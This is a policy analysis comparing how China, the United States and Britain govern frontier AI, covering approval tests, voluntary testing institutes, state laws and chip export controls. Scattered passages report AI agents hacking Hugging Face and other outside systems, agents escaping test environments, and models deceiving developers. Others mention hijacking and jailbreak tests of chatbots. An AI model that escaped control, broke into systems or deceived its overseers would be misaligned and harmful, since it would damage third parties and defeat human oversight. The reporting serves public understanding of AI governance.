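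Chinese regulators also move fast. They published a draft of the companion rules in December 2025 and finished them in April, and the rules were in force by July. They can enforce the rules without waiting for a court, by keeping an app out of app stores, calling in its managers or suspending it. In other countries, a new kind of service has often reached millions of people before the government decided who should regulate it.

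Critics argue that China's pre-release tests serve political control. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. The national standard largely supports this view. Its first group of risks, headed "socialist core values", includes harming the nation's image and undermining social stability. Providers must write at least 50 test questions for each risk in this group and in the group on discrimination, but only 20 for each remaining risk.

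None of the 31 risks specifically concerns weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A recipe for nerve gas would presumably count as endangering national security or someone's health, but a provider could fill its question bank without including a request for one. The pass mark is also too lenient for such dangers. Failing one time in ten is a nuisance if the chatbot's answers are rude or biased, but could lead to catastrophe if they are usable instructions for making a nerve agent.

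Defenders of the system can reasonably reply that much of the standard, such as its rules on privacy and copyright, has little to do with politics. More importantly, China already has an approval system. The CAC could add questions about pathogens to the filing test without waiting for a new law, while a government with no approval system would have to create one first. The Communist Party has its own reason to expand the test because, as Sheehan and Singer observe, an AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control.

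The reply is more convincing as a forecast than as an account of current practice. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the CAC, told CNR in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Extra questions would not fill that gap, because specialists have to try to break a model's safeguards and give it real tasks to find out what it can do. They would also need access to the model before its developer starts using it internally, a stage that the 2023 Measures exempt.

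## The American approach: voluntary federal commitments, state laws and chip controls

An American company does not need the government's permission to launch a chatbot. The federal government relies on companies to keep their promises and let officials test their models. California and New York, however, have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The federal government is much stricter about hardware, and anyone who knowingly sells China the most advanced American AI chips without a licence can go to prison.

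### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

The United States came closest to a national duty to report safety tests under Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time, had to tell the government and share its safety test results. Officials could not block a release, even if the results were bad.

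Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told officials to draw up a plan for American dominance in AI. The White House published the plan that July as *Winning the Race* (2025), usually called the AI Action Plan. In the foreword, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The main proposals are to remove regulations, build data centres faster and sell American AI systems to friendly countries. These are instructions to federal agencies, so they do not bind AI developers.

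Under the plan, CAISI is to check frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Officials are also to examine Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda and censorship.

### What CAISI can test

CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department, began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from its name in June 2025, four months after British ministers removed the word from the name of the UK's institute.

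OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements with CAISI in May 2026. Developers often supply a version with weakened safeguards so that testers can measure the model's capabilities as well as its refusals.

China's filing procedure has no equivalent of CAISI's testing. In 2025 CAISI's testers worked out how an attacker could take control of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. The attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But CAISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, because it cannot demand access to a model, delay its release or order a fix.

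CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models without an agreement because it can download them. In September 2025 it reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI is hardly neutral, since its department also promotes American AI abroad, but anyone who doubts the result can download the same model and repeat the test.

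### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest sellers of AI services, are not on the list.

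The text of the accord fits on one page. It calls for four layers of control at any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including any ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company, who checks them again;
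- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Companies should also make sure that their models do not break into computer systems. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the dates below. These dates come from a White House statement reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

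| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that its models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and review its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

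The public will easily see whether a company has hired an auditor, but learning what the auditor found will be harder, because the reports go to the company's own board and, as Stan points out, auditors don't have to finish by any set date. The January standards are internal, so two companies could both meet the deadline with very different tests.

A company that misses a date will face no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Trump described the accord as "morally binding". A company could still get into legal trouble by lying about its compliance. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, for example, are publicly traded, so telling investors about an audit that never took place could be securities fraud, while admitting that there had been no audit would only be embarrassing.

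The people involved disagree about whether the accord is enough. Amodei calls it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treats it as proof that the companies are "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. The task force was given 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and its report is due early in 2027. The title of AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) suggests that new duties are not the aim.

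### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The firmest American rules on frontier AI come from two states, California and New York. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the state amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
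| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Companies with the full duties | Annual revenue above US$500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million, then US$3 million for later violations |

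A large developer in California must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it will do then, and how it protects the model's parameters from theft. It must also cover models used only inside the company, which China's 2023 Measures exempt. The company sends the state a summary of the risks from this internal use, normally every three months. When it releases a new frontier model, it publishes a report on its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators had in them.

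SB 53 targets catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than US$1 billion in damage. The definition does not cover political content, and it requires the model to have contributed in a particular way, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

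Companies' duty to report incidents covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. It might not cover an agent that escaped and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone. Something close to this happened to Hugging Face, and the US-China incident channel is supposed to cover such events.

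Neither state can block a model's release, and neither requires the model to pass a test. Each company writes its own framework, and the state's attorney general can take it to court for not following it. This gives companies a reason to promise very little, but it can also make a voluntary promise enforceable. If one of the six signatories writes the accord's controls into its California framework, the state can punish it for abandoning them.

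The fines are too small to worry the companies much. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding in September at a valuation of roughly US$1.4 trillion, and California's maximum fine for a violation is less than a millionth of that. A public court case would probably hurt more, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has already sued OpenAI over hacking by its agents in the summer of 2026.

### The federal attempt to override the states

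The Trump administration argues that dozens of different state laws would slow American companies down and help China, but it has not yet managed to remove them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered too burdensome. But a president cannot repeal a state law, so companies still have to obey these laws unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

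In its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the White House (2026) asked Congress to override state laws on AI development. Congress has not enacted the proposal, which became harder to pass when Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections. They take control in January 2027 and are unlikely to override the state laws without replacing them with federal duties.

Congress could strike a bargain that makes something like the accord's audits compulsory and overrides the state laws in return. Trump would have to sign it, or two-thirds of each house would have to overturn his veto, which would take many Republican votes. Without him, the new majority can still use congressional committees to summon executives and demand documents, so the companies may have to explain in public what their auditors found. For now, nobody else in Washington has both the power to demand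 those answers and an obvious reason to do so.

### Chip controls on China

Washington's main tool for influencing Chinese AI is the export licence. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. The best are American designs, and US export rules apply to them even when a factory in Taiwan makes them. The Biden administration began restricting sales of these chips to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on licences.

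Trump has loosened one part of these controls. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would deny licenses to export Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip a generation behind the company's best, to China. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, while more advanced chips remain banned. Exported chips must already be on sale in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test them before they leave. A seller also can't send China more than half as much computing power as it sells to American customers. In December 2025, Trump announced that the government would take 25% of the proceeds.

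Supporters of the change thought that selling older chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia and pay for its research on newer ones. Critics replied that the H200 was still far better than anything Chinese factories could make in quantity, so the sales would help China train stronger models. The sales could have both effects.

The controls also had a large gap, because they covered selling or shipping a chip but let Chinese companies rent the same chip in someone else's data centre abroad and use it over the internet. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that selling advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company requires a licence wherever that company operates, but this did not prevent such rentals. The licence requirement had been in place since November 2023, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

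BIS moved to close the gap on 16 November 2026, with a rule that took effect three days later. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Data centre operators therefore have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. The rule also requires licences for sales to five more countries, four of them in South-East Asia.

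*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS openly aims to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models on American chips. The restriction limits how capable Chinese AI becomes and has little to do with how carefully Chinese developers test their models, so a Chinese company with an excellent safety record would face the same restriction as a reckless one.

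The rule's history shows how much these controls depend on the wider relationship with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the text as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual way for an agency to describe its own regulation. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

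Many in Congress want to make the controls harder to relax. The House has passed a bill that would extend them to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China. Any bill not enacted before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

### The case for staying ahead and regulating little

Bessent has made the administration's argument most clearly. During the Beijing summit in May, he told CNBC that China was willing to hold serious discussions "because we are in the lead" (*U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). If China led instead, it would have less reason to listen to American worries and more power to set the terms. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" America faced on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). By September he was saying that if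 China pulled away, "nothing else would matter".

According to Lawder, Bessent told CNBC that the government should look for the policy that produced "the most innovation and the highest level of safety". Trump was blunter. Hours before meeting Xi in September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this with Bessent's proposal that same week for an incident channel.

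Some evidence supports the claim about leverage, since looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit. But neither government has announced a Chinese safety commitment made in exchange for chips. The American lead may have helped bring Chinese officials into talks, but so far the two sides have agreed only to a dialogue and a communication channel, with no limits on either side's models.

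The other half of the argument is that early rules may target the wrong things. China's filing standard, for example, was written for chatbots and required a list of 10,000 suspicious keywords, but a year later the most alarming incidents involved agents that broke out of their test environments. Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations has also become less useful, because developers can now get impressive abilities with much less computing power by training a smaller model on a stronger one's answers.

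This argument is stronger against detailed technical rules than against laws like SB 53. A duty to publish a plan and report accidents doesn't go out of date as quickly as a list of keywords. California's law uses the same threshold, but a state agency has to propose updates to its definitions every year, and each company chooses its own tests.

Trump relies on prosecutors, who usually act after the harm is done. They may also have nobody to charge when an AI agent breaks into a computer without anyone asking it to, because the main federal law against hacking punishes people who *intentionally* enter a computer without permission.

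### Whether voluntary promises survive competition

A company that delays a model for another month of tests may lose customers and researchers to a rival that doesn't wait. Every developer might prefer that they all wait, but each has a reason not to wait alone. Critics of the accord therefore expect companies to keep their promises while doing so puts them at little disadvantage, and to break them when a rival is about to launch something better.

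In 2023 Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish safety reports on significant new models. In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users about three weeks before it published a safety report, explaining that the first version was experimental. A more serious case came to light on the day of the accord. Basu describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

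Defenders of the accord can answer that companies do not always give in to competitive pressure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed development before and would do so again. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed embarrassing incidents in which their models reached systems outside the tests. A joint promise with common dates is also easier to keep than one made alone, because each company knows that its main American rivals are paying for auditors too.

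Common dates will probably get companies to hire auditors, since doing so is a small burden. The dates do much less to settle what happens if an auditor finds a serious problem a week before a launch. The accord leaves that decision to the company's board, and the administration has weakened its own position by insisting that nothing matters more than staying ahead of China. An official who believes that will hesitate to press an American company to wait. If the company had promised in its framework to delay such a model, California could seek a fine under SB 53, but only after the release.

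## The British approach: government testing and existing regulators

A developer can launch a frontier model in Britain without telling the government, since Britain has no equivalent of China's filing procedure or California's SB 53. Most British law applies only when someone uses the model. The government relies instead on UK AISI, a state laboratory that several leading developers allow to test their models before release. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, wants to base an international agreement on its expertise.

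### Existing regulators and the 2023 white paper

In a March 2023 white paper, the Conservative government asked Britain's regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency; fairness; accountability; and a way for people to challenge a decision and get redress. The government chose not to write the principles into law, so a regulator can punish a company only for breaking a law it already enforces. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes this as governing AI "at point of use" without regulating the technology itself.

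A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan must satisfy the financial regulators and obey data protection law. A company selling AI that reads hospital scans must satisfy the medicines regulator. Ministers also ask the regulators for advice. In April 2026, two deputy governors of the Bank of England answered a request about AI in finance in *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (Breeden and Woods, 2026).

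This arrangement puts people who understand lending in charge of AI in lending, which is more sensible than assessing every chatbot against the same list of 31 risks. But none of these regulators is responsible for checking, before release, whether the model behind a bank's software could also help someone make a pathogen.

### The promised law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to fill this gap with "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). After winning the election, Labour said in the July King's Speech that it would seek to legislate.

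By 6 December 2026 the government had introduced no such bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced bills in 2023 and 2025 to create an AI authority, but neither became law. The government plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require data centres, IT providers and essential services such as energy and water to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The bill does not set safety rules for AI models.

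Ministers have wavered on whether more regulation is needed. In September a government spokesperson said that "we should not assume" existing rules would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. By 2 December the government had decided to seek international agreement before any dedicated law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

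The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was firmer on 6 December, telling the BBC that a law would be "counterproductive" if it cost Britain access to frontier models, and that no country could deal with the problem by legislating alone (Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). The government therefore has no bill to fulfil its manifesto promise and no date for one.

### What UK AISI does

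UK AISI, a research organisation within the science and technology ministry, grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. Many of its staff used to work at OpenAI and Google. Developers voluntarily give it access to unreleased models, sometimes under a written memorandum like the one it has with Google DeepMind. In late 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, published joint pre-release tests of an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model.

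The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes a session in May at which four experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. Sessions like this test a model's safeguards. The institute also tests capability, and in April it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that several governments then asked what they could learn from the institute's work.

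The AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025 but continued to work on loss of control. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, explained the institute's role to Parliament that year, writing that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

The AI Security Institute, which publishes some of its results, compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If testers find a dangerous hacking ability in a new closed model, they may therefore have only about half a year before similar abilities appear in open-weight models, which can't be withdrawn once released.

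UK AISI cannot demand access to a model, or order a company to fix it or delay its release. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), members of Parliament from three parties pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get early access, that companies will disclose incidents, or that they will act when the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than they do.

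The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Anthropic had been one of the institute's earliest partners, so a good relationship does not guarantee access to the next model.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, the AI Security Institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" but wanted to help the industry develop good practice that could later become formal standards. It also said that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models.

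### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, developed that last point in a four-page letter to Burnham, which the government published the next day. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Their evidence included Anthropic's report that AI led 26% of its research and development, and OpenAI's estimate that its researchers' use of AI agents in September was worth about twice their pay, excluding shares. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both figures.

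The directors told Burnham that there were "no known methods" for making a model act consistently as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. They also reported that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved even faster (Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

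According to the German blog ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), the directors also warned that companies use their most capable models internally for months before any government tester sees them. This seriously limits pre-release testing, because a model could help build its successor before being tested.

The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also called it highly uncertain whether AI could build better AI with no human involvement. Burnham was less cautious when he presented the letter to a parliamentary committee, adding that this prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

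Some of the evidence on development speed comes from the companies, which have reasons to sound advanced. Heavy spending on AI agents also does not prove that research is going faster. The findings on hacking are firmer because they come from the institute's own research. Burnham also told the committee that British organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The rise is probably real, but some of it may reflect victims looking harder for signs of AI.

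### The network of institutes

Britain's institute was the first of its kind, and other governments soon set up their own. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, launched a network of these institutes in San Francisco. The members run joint tests and compare methods so that laboratories can interpret each other's results. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

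China was not a founding member and, as far as is publicly known, has not joined since. Membership would be awkward for both sides because most of the network's members are American allies and China's counterpart, CnAISDA, is not set up to test models.

Britain cooperates most closely within a smaller group. Under an October 2026 agreement, the British and Canadian institutes will explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges, and will pass sensitive reports through channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand (Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026)). China cannot be part of that arrangement. A Chinese developer might also hesitate to give UK AISI an unreleased model, because it could reasonably fear that details would reach the US government.

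### Britain's contacts with Beijing

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China to Bletchley over objections from his own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, who endorsed the declaration.

Contacts since then have been less visible. In January 2026, Keir Starmer became the first British prime minister to visit Beijing in eight years, but the announced results were mainly about trade and travel. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with both the United States and China as their AI agents become more powerful.

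The most specific British proposal to China came from Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6. On 5 December 2026 she told the Doha Forum in Qatar that Britain and China could work together on AI despite their differences. "We can agree on crisis hotlines and incident reporting," she said, as quoted in Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026). In the words of *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026), she also asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent testers examine their models before release.

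Metreweli still described China as a security challenge, so the idea is hard to dismiss as naive. But she announced no agreement or timetable, and China had not publicly accepted a hotline with Britain.

Britain would have good reason to want its own incident channel with China. The US-China channel does not include Britain, so if an escaped Chinese AI agent attacked British hospitals, Britain might have to rely on the United States to pass on a warning. A British channel would raise the same practical questions as the American one.

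### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States at the Miami summit in December 2026. Burnham plans to use the presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, built around four guardrails from *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The table compares these guardrails with what Britain has at home, drawing on gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified.

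| Guardrail | What Burnham proposes | What Britain has now |
|---|---|---|
| Control | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | No power to halt a dangerous model's release |
| Transparency | Developers share what they know about risks and report incidents quickly | No general duty on developers to report incidents |
| Independent checks | Outside experts, possibly based inside the companies, check how risks are managed | Tests by UK AISI, if the developer agrees |
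| AI for good | AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it | Laws against particular uses, but too few safeguards for open-weight releases |

Britain would therefore be asking other countries to accept principles it has not yet put into its own law, and a Chinese or American negotiator could point this out.

UK AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other governments. The Budget provided £500 million for work including frontier AI testing and AI-powered cyber defences. The G20 could adopt the compact at its leaders' summit in November 2027, but Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long to act (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

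G20 leaders normally decide by consensus and issue political declarations, so the compact will probably not be legally binding. The parliamentary committee is more ambitious and has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. If that meant a treaty, negotiating one within a year would be unusually fast.

Even a declaration may be difficult to agree on, because China or the United States could cite the sovereignty language in September's G20 innovation statement to oppose independent checks on its developers. Burnham was careful to call his principles a start to a conversation about guardrails, "to use President Trump's phrase".

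*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing becomes too great. If that is right, the compact may matter most as a draft that governments can take up after a disaster. Burnham would still need to settle the details beforehand, because officials in an emergency will have little time to decide what an independent check involves.

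### Evidence and influence without legal power

Britain's approach is based on the idea that governments need to know what a model can do before they can agree on how to respond. UK AISI can produce test results on hacking or biological weapons that specialists in both China and the United States can examine, although it is not neutral, given Britain's alliance with Washington.

The institute may benefit from having no power to punish. A company can show it an embarrassing flaw without handing evidence to a regulator, and it can hire researchers who would rather study models than enforce rules. Britain is also fairly well placed to bring countries together. It persuaded both China and the United States to endorse the Bletchley Declaration, and both will be in the G20 during Britain's presidency.

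Critics reply that Britain depends on the goodwill of companies it cannot control. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and Google DeepMind, although based in London, belongs to an American company. According to Metreweli, UK AISI receives 0.004% of global spending on AI. If UK AISI finds that a model is dangerous, it cannot stop the developer from releasing it. Ritchie argues that models are now powerful enough to justify the binding regulation Labour promised.

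Reynolds responds that a law could make Britain's position worse by prompting developers to launch elsewhere. The risk is real, since American companies have released several AI products late in the European Union, where the rules are stricter. But they still sell their models there, even though the EU's AI Act places safety duties on the developers of the most capable ones.

The strength of his argument depends on what the law would require. If it included a power to block releases, a developer might well release its models in Britain last. A duty to report serious incidents would give the developer much less reason to stay away, particularly as California already requires such reports and New York will from January. The reports would also give UK AISI some of the evidence it now has to ask for.

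## Whether the commitments change what China does

Observers disagree about why China makes promises on AI safety. Some believe that its leaders increasingly fear losing control of advanced AI and will build on what they have signed. Others believe that the promises require little of China, improve its standing abroad and give its companies time to catch up. China's conduct so far does not fully fit either account. One Chinese company has delayed a model on safety grounds, but only for two weeks, and Beijing still does not make developers test for the dangers that Xi has warned about.

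### Fear of the technology, or a bid for time

The case that China is sincere starts with its officials' warnings about AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, collects them. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025 the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang said that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. MIRI wants an international agreement on AI, so it had a reason to choose encouraging quotations. But the warnings began well before Trump offered China a dialogue, so Beijing did not invent them for that dialogue.

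The outcome of earlier Chinese promises is better evidence. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, points out that a Chinese industry alliance drew up recommendations and a voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020. Regulators later drew on that work when they wrote binding rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The same alliance organised the safety pledges that Chinese companies made in December 2024, so those may become law too.

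Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, is more sceptical. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) advises American officials to doubt that guardrails nobody can enforce or verify will constrain China. Harding would judge China by whether it carries out its promises, and he saw growing evidence that it was not keeping the trade commitments it made in May, such as buying American soybeans. Trade is an imperfect guide, though, because China may save money by buying fewer soybeans but gains nothing from an AI that escapes control.

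Harding also cites analysts who think China's chip shortage could end within two to three years. If friendly talks kept the US from tightening its chip controls until then, China would benefit even if the talks achieved nothing else. The talks have not had that effect so far, since the US tightened the controls in the same week as the Shenzhen summit.

The sceptics' best evidence concerns open-weight models. In November 2026 the chairmen behind a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called China's open-weight releases a deliberate strategy, supported by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on its technology. They compared the models to the cheap Huawei equipment that spread through American telephone networks before Congress paid to remove it. Xi has encouraged such releases. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American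 Security in Washington, notes that he urged his audience in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech he called for early warning and emergency response. The two aims conflict, because once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them in response to a warning.

Xi may well both fear a runaway AI system and want Chinese companies to win. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), said that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe and both value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Xi's promises matter most when these two aims conflict, and companies have to choose between them every time they release a model.

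### What Chinese companies promised

Zhipu, a Beijing company that calls itself Z.ai abroad, was the only Chinese developer among the 16 that made safety pledges at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies, according to Singer. The signatories promised to decide in advance which risks they would not accept, and to publish a framework explaining how they would stay within those limits. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within the limits.

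In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. They promised to red-team their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for managing security. Singer finds some of the wording identical to the Seoul text and thinks one inspired the other. The Chinese version has more detail on protecting data and infrastructure and includes a passage on open-source safety, an area where Chinese companies are especially strong.

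The Seoul text centres on red lines, which the Chinese text lacks. A company that signed the Chinese text can therefore test a model, find something alarming and still release it without clearly breaking its commitments. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies.

The Chinese text may carry more weight at home, however. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, announced the text, and Chinese companies seldom ignore what a ministry wants. The Seoul pledges that Western companies signed did not have a ministry's backing.

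### What they have published since

Chinese developers have published very few safety results. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to a China Economic Review article, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm found test results tied to a particular model for only 31 of them, and nine of those had results available by launch day. The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of the models.

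These figures probably make the companies look somewhat worse than they are. They include models released before anyone had made a commitment, and developers often release one model in several sizes that a single report could cover. Companies may also have run tests privately, and any that filed a public service with regulators had to test its outputs. But testing privately does not fulfil a promise to be open about a model's limitations.

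Z.ai's model card (the document a developer publishes alongside a model) for *GLM-5.3* gives scores on 16 tests of ability but no results on whether the model refuses dangerous requests. In it, Z.ai admits that the model's hacking skills "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai appears to report its scores honestly. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, it gave its previous model, GLM-5.2, 24.4%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported 21.4%.

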